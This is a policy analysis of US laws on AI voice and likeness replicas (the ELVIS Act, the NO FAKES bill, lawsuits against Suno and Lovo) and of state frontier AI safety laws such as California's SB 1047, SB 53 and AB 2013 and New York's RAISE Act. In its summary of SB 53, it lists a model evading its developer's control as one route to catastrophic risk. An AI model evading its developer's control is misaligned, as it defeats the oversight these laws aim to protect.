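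No court had interpreted the Act by the end of its first year, according to *From Graceland to Capitol Hill*, a law firm's review. According to The Licensing Letter, the first lawsuit under the Act did not involve AI. Music Business Worldwide's *Johnny Cash estate hits Coca-Cola with ELVIS Act lawsuit* reported that the trust that controls Cash's publicity rights sued Coca-Cola in November 2025 over a college football commercial, alleging that the company had hired a tribute singer to mimic him. Coca-Cola admits that the voice isn't Cash's but denies using a sound-alike. The admission doesn't help it much, because the Act also covers simulated voices. In May 2026 Coca-Cola asked the judge to dismiss the claims, according to American Songwriter's *Coca-Cola Denies Claims in Johnny Cash Estate Lawsuit*, and the case does not seem to have produced a ruling on the Act yet.

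The owners of Elvis Presley's rights brought the Act into litigation over AI music on November 6, 2026, when they sued Suno in a federal court in California. They filed nearly 50 recordings of Suno songs that they say infringe Presley's likeness and their copyrights, as Henderson (2026) reports in *Elvis Presley estate shakes up licensing, copyright lawsuit against AI music generator*. Suno responded that it doesn't allow prompts naming specific artists or songs and that it is always strengthening its guardrails.

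The tools clause seems to fit Suno poorly, since most of its customers presumably want a song and don't care whether it sounds like anyone in particular. The estate could more easily argue that Suno knowingly made Presley's voice available to the public, though Suno could reply that its users did that.

The Presley plaintiffs also rely heavily on copyright. They and a second group of music owners accuse Suno of infringing 859 works and want it to destroy unauthorized copies, including those in its datasets (So, 2026, *Elvis Presley Enterprises claims Suno violated Tennessee’s ELVIS Act*). A likeness claim can win damages and stop the imitations, but the plaintiffs need copyright to reach the training data.

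### What older state law could already do

Singers won lawsuits over imitations of their voices long before AI. *Similarities to Waits v. Frito-Lay, Midler v. Ford* (2026) compares the Cash suit with two of them. After Bette Midler declined to sing in a Ford commercial in the 1980s, Ford's advertising agency hired one of her former backing singers to imitate her. A federal appeals court held in 1988 that imitating a distinctive, widely known voice to sell a product was unlawful under California law. Tom Waits won more than $2 million on the same principle after Frito-Lay used a sound-alike to sell corn chips.

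*Lehrman v. Lovo* (2025) extended this kind of protection to AI clones of people who were not famous. Employees of Lovo, a start-up that sells AI-generated speech, anonymously hired the voice actors Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage through the freelance site Fiverr and paid Lehrman $1,200 and Sage $400. The actors allege Lovo told them the recordings were only for research and internal tests. Lehrman later heard what sounded like his voice on a podcast, speaking as an AI chatbot. The actors say Lovo was selling clones of their voices under the names Kyle Snow and Sally Coleman.

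In July 2025 Judge J. Paul Oetken of the federal court in Manhattan dismissed their trademark claims and most of their copyright claims. Copyright lets anyone imitate the sound of a recording, so the cloned speech did not infringe. But he let them proceed under New York's 1903 privacy statute, which legislators later extended to voices, and on claims for breach of contract and deceptive business practices. The ruling only let the case proceed, so Lovo could still win.

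A performer in New York or California could therefore already sue a company that sold a clone. The older laws vary by state, work less well against a fan who posts a song in a cloned voice for free, and give the singer no quick way to get it removed. In Tennessee, the ELVIS Act covers songs posted for free. Congress would have to create a takedown system for them, because the one in copyright law handles only copyright complaints.

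### The federal right

The 2026 NO FAKES bill is the fourth version in about three years, after a discussion draft in 2023 and bills in 2024 and 2025 (Manatt, *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act*, 2026). The Senate Judiciary Committee sent the bill to the full Senate in June (text in U.S. Senate, *NO FAKES Act of 2026*, 2026).

The bill would give every individual, famous or not, a federal property right to authorize digital replicas of their voice and visual likeness. A replica must be newly created, computer-generated, highly realistic and readily identifiable as a particular person. A cartoon of a senator would not qualify. Neither would the human impersonator's voice in the Cash case, because no computer generated it.

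People could license the right but not sell it while alive, and creditors could not take it in a bankruptcy. A living person's licence could last at most ten years and would have to be in writing, with a reasonably specific description of the intended uses. For someone under 18, a licence could last at most five years, would end when they turned 18, and would need a court's approval. These rules would stop a desperate young actor from signing away the right for life. The rules would not apply to licences under a union contract that addresses replicas. A film made under a valid licence could stay in use after the licence expired.

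After death the right would pass to heirs for ten years. They could renew it for five years at a time, up to 70 years after the death, by showing authorized public use of the voice or likeness in the preceding two years. The committee's version counts the commercial availability of a recording as public use, so the heirs of almost any recording artist could keep renewing, while the heirs of people without public careers would usually hold the right for only ten years. Presley died in 1977, so his heirs could register soon after the law took effect and, by renewing, hold the right until 2047.

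### Liability, takedown and damages

Two kinds of conduct would create liability. One is making an unauthorized replica available to the public. The other is distributing a product or service that meets any of these tests:

- its maker primarily designed it to produce unauthorized replicas of a "specifically identified" person or people
- it has only limited commercially significant use apart from that
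- its maker markets it for that purpose

The NO FAKES bill's tests are nearly the same as those Congress used in 1998 for devices that break copy protection. They are harder for a plaintiff to meet than Tennessee's because the product has to be aimed at specifically identified people. A service that clones whatever voice a customer uploads might meet none of them.

Liability would also depend on what the defendant knew. A platform that hosts users' posts would be liable only after a valid notice or a court order, or if it deliberately avoided receiving one. Most other defendants would be liable only if they actually knew the replica was unauthorized or wilfully avoided finding out. Labelling a replica "made with AI" would not be a defence.

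After a notice, a platform would have to remove the replica as soon as technologically and practically feasible. Sites that mainly carry users' uploads would also have to keep out later copies that matched the replica's digital fingerprint, a code computed from the file. They could choose the fingerprinting method. A cryptographic hash, the simplest kind the bill mentions, changes completely if someone alters a single bit, so trimming a second of silence from a song would prevent a match.

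Platforms would not otherwise have to search for replicas. They rely heavily on Section 230, the law that usually shields websites from suits over their users' posts, but it would not protect them from claims under the bill. The bill classes the new right as intellectual property, and Section 230 does not cover intellectual property claims.

A winning plaintiff could collect actual damages plus the defendant's profits, or a fixed sum if that was larger:

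| Defendant | Fixed sum for an unauthorized replica |
|---|---|
| An individual | $5,000 per work |
| An online platform making a good-faith effort to comply | $25,000 per work |
| An online platform not making that effort | $5,000 per copy, display or transmission, up to $750,000 per work |
| Any other company | $25,000 per work |

If a court counted each view as a display, a careless platform would reach the $750,000 cap after 150 views of one song. That cap is five times the maximum award for wilful copyright infringement. Courts could also issue injunctions and, for malicious or knowing violations, award punitive damages.

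The bill exempts news, documentaries, biographies, commentary, criticism, scholarship, satire, parody and fleeting uses, unless the replica depicts sexually explicit conduct. A documentary would lose its exemption if the replica gave the false impression that the person had taken part.

### A cloned song, step by step

Suppose Marta is a living singer with an exclusive record contract. Joel, a fan, uses a general-purpose music model to make a ballad in her voice, and the result is good enough to fool people.

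If Joel keeps the song on his laptop, nobody is liable, because the bill covers only replicas that reach the public. If he posts it on a video site knowing that Marta never agreed, he is liable for $5,000 or for her losses plus his profits, whichever is greater. Marta or her record company could sue.

The maker of the music model would not be liable. The bill protects anyone who distributes a product or service from liability for the replicas that users publish, unless the product itself meets one of the three tests. A general music generator meets none of them, and the bill would not require its maker to block prompts that include Marta's name. The maker would lose that protection if it advertised the model with "make your own Marta album". If Joel had used an app built only to sing like Marta, the company behind the app would owe at least $25,000.

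The video site has no duty to act until Marta or her label sends a notice. It must then remove the song and block matching copies. If it ignores the notice, it faces liability of at least $25,000, and up to $750,000 if a court finds that it made no good-faith effort to follow the rules.

Joel might also pay a distributor to put the song on streaming services. The bill names such suppliers, so the distributor would be liable for $25,000 if it knew the replica was unauthorized and didn't withdraw it. A streaming service that took the song from the distributor would face similar liability.

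If Joel posted anonymously, Marta could ask a court clerk for a subpoena ordering the site to identify him. No judge would have to review the request first. If Joel thinks the song is a parody, he can send the site a counter-notice, but a notary must witness his signature in person. Unless Marta sues, the site may then restore the song after at least 14 days, but it doesn't have to.

### What happens to state likeness laws

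The NO FAKES bill would displace state claims over digital replicas in expressive works such as songs and films, except those based on statutes or common law that existed on January 2, 2025. The ELVIS Act would therefore survive, including its clause on tools, as would the California and New York replica laws that took effect on January 1, 2025. States could still pass new laws on sexually explicit or election-related replicas.

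In practice, the bill would freeze state law on replicas in songs and films roughly as it stood at the start of 2025. Presley's estate could still sue Suno under Tennessee law, and the federal protection for general-purpose models wouldn't cover that claim. A company operating nationally would have to follow both the federal rules and the older state ones. Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026) reports a complaint from NetChoice, a technology trade group, that the bill fails to deliver the uniform standard its sponsors promised, and the complaint seems right.

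The clause does not affect state laws on AI safety. Displacing those would require other legislation, such as the package that Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican and one of the bill's lead sponsors, was negotiating with the White House in June.

### Hollywood, the labels and the platforms

SAG-AFTRA, the union for actors and broadcasters, collected more than 16,000 signatures on an open letter supporting the NO FAKES bill. The recording industry has lobbied for the bill from the start, and the Motion Picture Association, the main studios' trade group, endorsed the 2024 version. Senator Marsha Blackburn's office (2026) also lists as supporters the photo agency Getty Images, the American Medical Association, the sexual assault organisation RAINN and the American Federation of Musicians, which is suing two of the record companies that back the bill.

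TikTok and YouTube support the NO FAKES bill, and OpenAI and IBM endorsed the 2024 version. The bill would protect platforms that follow a clear procedure, and it would protect model makers from liability for what users publish. The technology companies most comfortable with the bill are ones that it requires little of or that already run takedown systems, which is probably not a coincidence.

The Recording Industry Association of America argues in *Unanimous Senate Action Advances NO FAKES Act* that the bill reduces costly litigation and lets American AI companies compete globally. The Justice Department used competitiveness to argue against paid training licences in the OpenAI case. The record labels can also cite competitiveness in support of the bill because a replica right, unlike a duty to license training data, would hardly slow a model developer.

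### The satire objection

Opposition comes mainly from free speech groups and parts of the technology industry. The Electronic Frontier Foundation signed a letter asking the committee not to advance the bill. Writing for the group, Mullin (2026) argues in *The NO FAKES Act Could Silence Satire, Commentary, And News* that a law aimed at harmful impersonation would make lawful speech easier to suppress. Trendacosta (2026), in *Tell Congress*, calls the bill another layer of internet censorship. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression also opposes it.

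Supporters can point to the satire exemption and the penalty for false notices. Anyone who knowingly misrepresents a replica as unauthorized, or who sends a notice without considering the exemptions in good faith, would owe at least $25,000, a much stronger deterrent than copyright law has. But the same penalty would apply to counter-notices, so a comedian trying to get a clip restored would have to risk it and also pay a notary.

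The critics' argument about platforms is stronger. A site loses nothing by removing a lawful parody, but could owe a large sum for leaving up something a court later finds unlawful. The bill reduces damages for a platform that reasonably believed the material wasn't a replica, but not for one that knew it was a replica and reasonably believed it was satire. To keep its legal protection under copyright law, a platform generally has to restore material after a valid counter-notice unless the owner sues. Under NO FAKES, the platform could choose not to restore it, so a satirical video about an election could easily stay down until after the vote.

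Congress could fix these problems fairly easily by extending the reasonable-belief rule to satire and the other exemptions, dropping the notary requirement, and making platforms restore material when nobody sues. The labels might object to mandatory restoration because it would make takedowns less final.

Blackburn replies that the bill poses no threat to free speech. On the Senate floor, she described it as a tool against online scams that would plainly be illegal offline, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026). Her reply doesn't address the worry about over-removal, and it slightly oversells the bill. The bill would cover a fake advertisement with a cloned celebrity, but it probably wouldn't cover a criminal who phones a grandmother in her grandson's voice, because the caller isn't making a replica available to the public.

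### One senator's objection

Blackburn and Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, introduced the bill with two other lead sponsors on May 20, 2026. By the time the committee reported it, Coons had fifteen co-sponsors, eight Republicans and seven Democrats. The Judiciary Committee approved it by voice vote on June 18, according to Donaldson (2026) of the law firm Holland & Knight. The sponsors said it passed "unanimously", but a voice vote doesn't record individual positions. Republicans Ted Cruz, Mike Lee and Eric Schmitt and Democrat Alex Padilla raised concerns at the meeting, mostly about speech. The committee also added a defence for replicas that resemble an obscure person purely by coincidence.

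On September 30 Blackburn asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which skips a formal vote unless a senator objects. Cruz, who had voted for the bill in committee, objected. He asked whether the law might cover the AI-generated images and videos that President Trump shares, or satire from The Onion, but told Blackburn, "I am happy to work with you." Coons replied that NO FAKES was "the most baked, ready-to-go AI-related bill there is". Cruz objected again on November 17.

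Cruz's examples are weaker than the argument about platforms. The Onion publishes mostly text, and a court would have little trouble calling its work satire. Trump's videos are a harder case because some of them only flatter or insult, and a judge would have to decide whether that is "bona fide" commentary. But a platform would more likely take the video down without the question ever reaching a court.

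One senator can't block a bill forever, because the majority leader could schedule a normal vote. But that uses several days of floor time and in practice needs 60 senators to end debate. The sponsors also have little time left, because bills that haven't passed expire when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027. One of the lead sponsors, Thom Tillis, didn't run for re-election, and Blackburn was running for governor.

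Cruz blocked the NO FAKES bill even though it had a finished text and wide industry support. The day before, he had used the same procedure to block a separate AI safety bill.

### What a frontier developer would have to do

A frontier developer could comply with NO FAKES without changing how it trains a model. The bill doesn't restrict training on recordings of people's voices or require filters, watermarks, safety tests or incident reports, and liability doesn't depend on a model's size or capabilities. Developers of open models would do especially well, because they would keep their protection from liability even if someone adapted their published weights to sing like a particular singer and distributed the result. The person who did so could be liable.

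Most of the duties would come from how a developer markets its model and hosts what users make with it. A developer could not advertise the model as a way to imitate particular people without their consent. If it also ran a public feed of users' creations, as OpenAI did with its Sora video app, it would probably count as a platform and have to handle notices, fingerprints and removals, which is ordinary work for a large company. The bill also provides that using a tool to find and remove material doesn't by itself prove that a company knew about a particular violation, so developers would have little legal reason to avoid looking for violations. Copyright litigation, by contrast, has tended to discourage developers from disclosing information about their training data.

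A voice that the developer itself chooses is a harder case. In May 2024 OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT voice called Sky after Scarlett Johansson, who had turned down an offer to voice the product, complained that it sounded eerily like her. OpenAI said the voice belonged to another actress. Under the bill, Johansson would have to show that Sky was readily identifiable as her and that OpenAI knew it. The coincidence defence wouldn't help OpenAI, because it covers only resemblance to people who lack public recognition or whose voices have no commercial value. OpenAI might still claim the protection for general-purpose products, since it was offering a chatbot that happened to speak in that voice, but the bill is unclear on whether that protection would apply.

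State law could matter more to developers. In the summer of 2026, the musician Jason Isbell and others brought a class action against Suno, arguing that its model has encoded artists' identities and that users can call them up by name (Vermeer, 2026, *Elvis Presley Enterprises Takes Suno to Court Under Tennessee's ELVIS Act*). If a court accepted that theory, the model itself would infringe, and filtering its outputs might not fix that. General-purpose language models encode a great deal about how famous people talk, so their developers would have reason to worry too. NO FAKES wouldn't protect them, because it leaves the older state claims in place.

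## California and New York: likeness laws and safety laws in the same sessions

Congress has passed neither the NO FAKES bill nor a frontier AI safety law. California and New York have passed both likeness and safety laws, sometimes within days of each other. They are therefore the best places to look for crowding out, in which one policy goal uses up the votes, time or bargaining power that another needed.

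### Two signatures and a veto

On September 17, 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on digital replicas at SAG-AFTRA's headquarters in Los Angeles. AB 2602 voids a contract term that lets a producer use a replica in place of a performer's own work if the contract lacks a reasonably specific description of the intended uses and the performer had neither a lawyer nor a union. AB 1836 requires the heirs' consent to use a dead performer's replica in a film or recording, with damages of at least $10,000. SAG-AFTRA had made both bills a legislative priority. The Motion Picture Association opposed them at first, but Variety reported that it became neutral after legislators added protection for standard post-production techniques and free speech.

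A much more contentious bill was still on Newsom's desk. SB 1047, by the San Francisco Democrat Scott Wiener, covered models whose training cost more than $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers would have had to submit safety plans to the state attorney general and be able to turn off the models they controlled, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The attorney general could have held them liable if those models caused harm or imminent threats to public safety. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Elon Musk, who owned the rival developer xAI, supported it.

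Three advocacy groups sponsored SB 1047: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action. Their press release, *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), listed SAG-AFTRA and more than 180 artists among the bill's supporters. Many of those artists had signed an open letter to Newsom. Government Technology named J.J. Abrams, Shonda Rhimes, Jane Fonda and Pedro Pascal among the signatories, along with the union's president, Fran Drescher, and its chief negotiator, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland. The signatories thanked Newsom for the replica laws but wrote that SB 1047 "is not about protecting artists — it's about protecting everyone."

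Voice actors also asked for both kinds of law. On September 19 the National Association of Voice Actors (NAVA, 2024) joined other organisations in a letter urging Newsom to sign SB 1047 and AB 2013, a bill on disclosing training data. He signed AB 2013 on September 28, bringing to three the bills he had approved that month that served performers' own interests. The next day he vetoed SB 1047, which performers had backed for everyone's benefit.

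### Newsom's reasons

Newsom (2024) objected mainly that SB 1047 selected models by their cost and size. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public a "false sense of security". He also objected that it did not account for whether a system was used in a high-risk setting or handled sensitive data, and that it would impose strict standards on even the most basic uses of a large model. He agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe, and accepted that California might have to act alone.

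Newsom's argument about size is not very convincing. A law on large models doesn't prevent the state from passing another on small ones, and a year later he signed a safety law that also used a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The later law dropped most of what the industry disliked about SB 1047, which suggests the duties and liability mattered more to him than the threshold.

One passage in the veto message does look like crowding out. Newsom wrote that he had signed more than a dozen bills on "specific, known risks" in the previous 30 days, and he listed deepfakes and workforce disruption among the risks legislators had addressed. The replica laws were presumably among those bills, and they helped him present the veto as a preference for one kind of regulation over another. But he would still have had about ten bills to point to without them, and the industry's objections had nothing to do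 with actors. The California Chamber of Commerce thanked him for stopping a bill that it said would have stifled innovation.

### What SB 53 requires

Wiener tried again in 2025 with SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after the veto, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and most of its duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million.

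The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The model must contribute in one of a few ways, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon, committing certain crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) sets out the main duties:

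- A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, secures its models and uses outside evaluators.
- Every frontier developer must publish a report when it releases a new model, and a large one must include summaries of its risk assessments.
- A large developer must send the state a summary of the risks from using its models internally, normally every three months.
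- Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.
- They may not retaliate against covered employees who disclose catastrophic risks.

SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation, and it does not require an outside audit or let the state block a release. A developer writes its own safety plan, and the state can penalise it for breaking the plan but has little say over the plan's quality. However, SB 53 does require developers to report dangerous incidents, which none of California's copyright or likeness laws do.

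The advocacy groups Encode, Economic Security California Action and the Secure AI Project sponsored SB 53. Anthropic endorsed it three weeks before Newsom signed it. OpenAI asked him to treat companies as compliant if they followed federal or European rules instead. Performers' contribution to SB 53 is less clear than their contribution to SB 1047, but celebrity support matters less when a leading developer openly backs a bill.

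### A training data law that reveals little

AB 2013, the other bill the voice actors had asked for, requires developers to post a summary of their training data on their websites. It applies to any generative AI system offered to Californians and released since January 2022, regardless of the developer's size. The summary must address twelve topics, including who owns or supplied the datasets, their approximate size, whether they contain copyrighted or personal material, and whether the developer bought or licensed them. The bill had support from privacy and transparency groups and the Concept Art Association, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. A coalition including CalChamber and the trade group TechNet opposed it unless legislators amended it.

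Developers have complied with short, general disclosures. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* consists of five short paragraphs, in which the company acknowledges using "data that may be protected by copyright" and says its datasets contain trillions of tokens. Anthropic wrote more, but Goodwin's *California’s AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026) notes that neither company named any dataset.

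Johnston argues in *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?* that Anthropic's document does not meet even the statute's minimum requirements. Anthropic put its training data at "billions of tokens", although Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion in 2024. It did not mention the print books it had bought and scanned. An AI detector classified the whole text as machine-written. Johnston still thinks it may be the best disclosure among its peers.

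He also criticizes the law itself. AB 2013 requires no information about dangerous material in a dataset, such as text on biological weapons, or about how the developer filtered it out. Two of the twelve topics concern intellectual property and licensing, and two concern information about consumers. Adding a thirteenth topic on weapons would have been easy and would have given safety researchers information that SB 53 doesn't clearly provide either.

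The statute has no penalty of its own. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, expects any enforcement to go through California's Unfair Competition Law, probably at the attorney general's discretion. As of January 2026, the attorney general had not issued guidance or begun enforcing the law.

### How a suit over training data could undo the safety laws

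Musk's xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, sued California over AB 2013 on December 29, 2025. It argues that the law is too vague, that it takes the company's trade secrets without compensation, and that it forces the company to speak, in violation of the First Amendment. Judge Jesus Bernal refused in March 2026 to suspend the law during the case. He criticised xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals", according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on November 18 and had not ruled ten days later, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

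The free speech argument also threatens SB 53, because that law too makes companies publish information. The size of the threat depends largely on which test the appeals court applies. xAI wants strict scrutiny, under which California would have to show that it has a compelling reason for the law and that the law fits that reason tightly. Bernal applied a middle standard, intermediate scrutiny. California prefers the lenient test that courts use when the government requires businesses to disclose plain, uncontroversial facts. If the court chose strict scrutiny, nearly any disclosure law could be at risk, including New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, as Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* explains.

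The trade secret argument threatens SB 53 less than AB 2013, because SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets from what they publish and AB 2013 has no such provision. A narrow ruling for xAI could therefore leave the safety laws intact.

In 2026 Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a safety group, filed a brief with 28 scholars and civil society groups defending California's training data law, which voice actors had wanted. Ben Rashkovich, one of the safety group's lawyers, thinks the state will probably win. Voice actors had asked Newsom to sign a safety bill in 2024. Musk supported SB 1047, but a lawsuit by a company he runs could undo that bill's successor.

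It would be unfair to blame AB 2013 for this, because a company that objects to compelled disclosure could have sued over SB 53 instead. But AB 2013 was an easier target because it is vague about how much detail it requires and does not protect trade secrets.

### AB 412 dies in committee

AB 2013 lets an artist find out that a company used copyrighted images, but not whether it used hers. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 412 was meant to fill that gap. The Concept Art Association, SAG-AFTRA and the voice actors' association sponsored it. The Assembly passed it 45 to 16 in May 2025, but in July it stalled until the next year. Mullin (2025), writing for EFF in *California A.B. 412 Stalls Out*, welcomed the delay as a victory for innovation.

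By June 2026 legislators had narrowed the bill. The owner of a registered work could ask a developer whether it had trained on the work, and the developer would have 30 days to search its datasets and send a list of matches. The search would have to find cropped, resized and reformatted copies. The owner could sue for $1,000 per violation, and each further day of delay would count as a separate violation. The bill exempted models trained only on licensed, public domain or freely downloadable data.

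The Business Software Alliance (BSA, 2026) complained that companies would face "massive statutory liability" for failing to answer demands they often could not satisfy. Alajaji (2026), writing for EFF, argued that the many pending lawsuits showed copyright holders could already protect themselves. Staff of the California Senate Judiciary Committee answered this well in *AB 412 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2026). They wrote that without the bill, an artist can learn whether a model used a particular work only by suing, which many artists can't afford. The staff were less sure whether federal copyright law would displace the bill.

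According to *OpenAI Urges Lawmakers to Drop Copyright Focus* (Wu, 2025), OpenAI's copyright counsel, Mark Gray, urged a legislative panel in December 2025 to concentrate on particular uses of AI, such as deepfakes, and not to require disclosure to copyright holders. A deepfake law mostly binds the people who make or post the fake, so it would put little burden on OpenAI.

The Senate Judiciary Committee approved AB 412 12–0. The bill then went to the Appropriations Committee, which reviews costs, although the Judiciary Committee's analysis had marked it as having no fiscal effect. Appropriations put it on the suspense file, a list of bills that the committee later releases or stops all at once. On August 13, 2026, the committee held the bill, ending its chances for the session.

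### New York signs first and amends later

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, also signed her replica laws in front of the union, which had championed both bills. She signed them at SAG-AFTRA's New York office on December 11, 2025, according to NYC CLC's *Gov. Hochul Signs Union-Backed A.I. Bills at SAG-AFTRA New York Office*. One law makes advertisers disclose conspicuously when an ad includes a "synthetic performer", a computer-made human who is not a real person, with a penalty of $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for each later one. The other requires consent from a dead performer's heirs before anyone uses a replica of the performer in an audiovisual work. It allows punitive damages, and Debevoise's *New York Enacts Landmark AI & Right of Publicity Laws* (2025) notes that it exempts parody, satire, criticism and commentary.

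Eight days later Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, sponsored by Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes. The legislature had passed it in June, and the original version was stricter than SB 53. After the technology industry lobbied against it, Hochul proposed to scale it back, and lawmakers agreed to make her changes the following year if she signed the original, according to *New York governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety*. She signed the amended version on March 27, 2026, before any of the original duties took effect.

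| | RAISE as passed in June 2025 | RAISE as amended in March 2026 | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on release | No release that creates an unreasonable risk of critical harm | None | None |
| Outside audit | Every year | None | None |
| Large developers | Over $5 million of computing on one model and $100 million in total | Over $500 million in annual revenue | Over $500 million in annual revenue |
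| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in imminent danger | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | No specific section | Yes |

The most important provision the amendments removed was the limit on release, which would have let New York penalise a company for releasing a model that was too dangerous. The amended act mostly penalises failures to publish, report or tell the truth.

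New York added two things that California lacks. Large developers must file a disclosure statement and pay a fee towards the regulator's costs before they may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, and they must renew the statement at least every two years. The requirement is modest, but it creates a register of companies. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will also have broad power to write rules, so it could demand more later without a new law. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

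### Did the actors' laws cost the safety laws anything?

Both legislatures passed the replica bills and the safety bills, so votes and floor time did not limit either kind. The main resistance to every safety bill came from technology companies and their trade groups, once the bill reached the governor. Those companies were hardly affected by the replica bills, which were more naturally opposed by film studios and advertisers. In California the studios' association stopped objecting after legislators made some amendments. A governor could therefore sign a replica law without losing much support from Silicon Valley.

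Opponents of the safety laws also have far more money than supporters do. Johnston says OpenAI's affiliates are behind a $140 million super PAC, a political fund meant to punish state lawmakers who pass even light AI regulation. That money would explain Hochul's cuts to the RAISE Act much better than anything the actors' union did.

The evidence also suggests that performers don't lose interest in safety once they have their own law. Newsom had already signed both replica laws when Drescher and Crabtree-Ireland signed the artists' letter, which thanked him for those laws and asked for SB 1047 as well. The letter shows that they were willing to ask, but not how hard they would have fought. Signing it took little effort, and nobody in Sacramento had offered to trade the replica laws for the safety bill.

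The replica laws may also have crowded out the safety laws in a subtler way, though any such effect was probably small. Governors like to be seen acting on AI, and a ceremony with famous actors lets them do so without upsetting any developer. Newsom cited his narrower bills when he vetoed SB 1047, and Hochul held her ceremony before signing the RAISE Act, which she had already arranged to weaken. But neither governor needed the actors to show action on AI, since Newsom had a dozen other bills and Hochul had been negotiating over the RAISE Act for months.

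Two states can't settle the matter, and these two aren't independent cases, because New York copied much of its final text from California. Both have Democratic governors, Democratic legislatures and large entertainment unions that were already organised after the 2023 strikes. Committee analyses and press releases also wouldn't show private bargaining, or a safety bill that a legislator decided not to introduce because deepfakes seemed more urgent.

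Crowding out is also less likely in state legislatures than in Congress. California's governor acts on about a thousand bills a year, so two more on digital replicas add little to the workload. Congress passes far fewer, and its leaders often combine unrelated measures into one package to pass them. Neither California nor New York put performers' rights and frontier safety in the same bill, so no union had to give up one to get the other.

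## The 2025 fight over a ban on state AI laws

In 2025 Congress nearly blocked state likeness laws and state AI safety laws. House Republicans added a sentence to the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a 940-page budget bill that carried most of President Trump's agenda. The sentence would have barred states for ten years from enforcing any law "regulating artificial intelligence models, artificial intelligence systems, or automated decision systems". The House passed the bill 215–214 on May 22 (Sullivan, 2025, *A Federal AI Power Move... without a Real Preemption Clause*). Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who voted for it, said two weeks later that she hadn't known the ban was there.

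### Why the ban was in a budget bill

The idea came from Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute, who in May 2024 proposed a "learning period" during which states would hold off on regulating AI. According to Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*, OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz later asked the White House for preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. OpenAI and Google wanted a national framework to replace the state laws, but the House bill did not include one. Anthropic's Dario Amodei called the ban "far too blunt an instrument".

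Budget bills can pass the Senate with a simple majority instead of the usual 60 votes, but every provision has to affect the budget. Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore made the ban a condition of federal funding. A state would have to stop enforcing its AI laws only if it took a share of a new $500 million fund, about $10 million per state. A state that took the money would also risk losing its share of an existing $42.5 billion broadband programme. The Senate's parliamentarian ruled that this was enough of a connection to the budget, which surprised lobbyists on both sides.

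### What the ban would have covered

The House version of the ban exempted criminal penalties and "generally applicable" laws, meaning laws that treat AI like anything else, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Law Preemption Report* (2025). The older rules against sound-alikes would have survived. Tennessee's ELVIS Act was a harder case because its clause on tools singles out AI companies. Laws that cover only computer-made replicas, such as California's on dead performers, were probably at greater risk of being blocked.

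That argument did not apply to frontier safety laws, because they regulate only AI developers. SB 53 and the RAISE Act, both still unsigned in June 2025, relied on civil penalties, so the exemption for criminal penalties would not have protected them.

### The opposition

Musicians' and actors' groups objected the day after the House vote, when 33 organizations signed the Human Artistry Campaign's *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025). The signatories included SAG-AFTRA, the Recording Academy and the voice actors' association. They pointed out that Congress normally sets a minimum of federal protection before it displaces state rules, and they asked senators to drop the whole provision rather than add an exemption for artists. The major record labels' trade group did not sign.

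Most of the other opponents had different concerns. Forty state attorneys general wrote that the ban would leave them unable to protect consumers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Bipartisan Coalition of State AGs Oppose 10-Year AI Regulation Ban* (2025). Seventeen Republican governors objected that it took away states' powers. Parents whose children had died after online harms also wrote to Congress. AI safety groups, including Encode, Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Future of Life Institute, lobbied against the ban too.

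Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee became the most prominent Republican critic. According to Axios' *What the AI pause collapse signals for tech policy* (2025), she was motivated mainly by her state's AI laws and her long campaign for the Kids Online Safety Act. In late June she, Josh Hawley and Rand Paul reportedly signed a letter asking Majority Leader John Thune to remove the ban.

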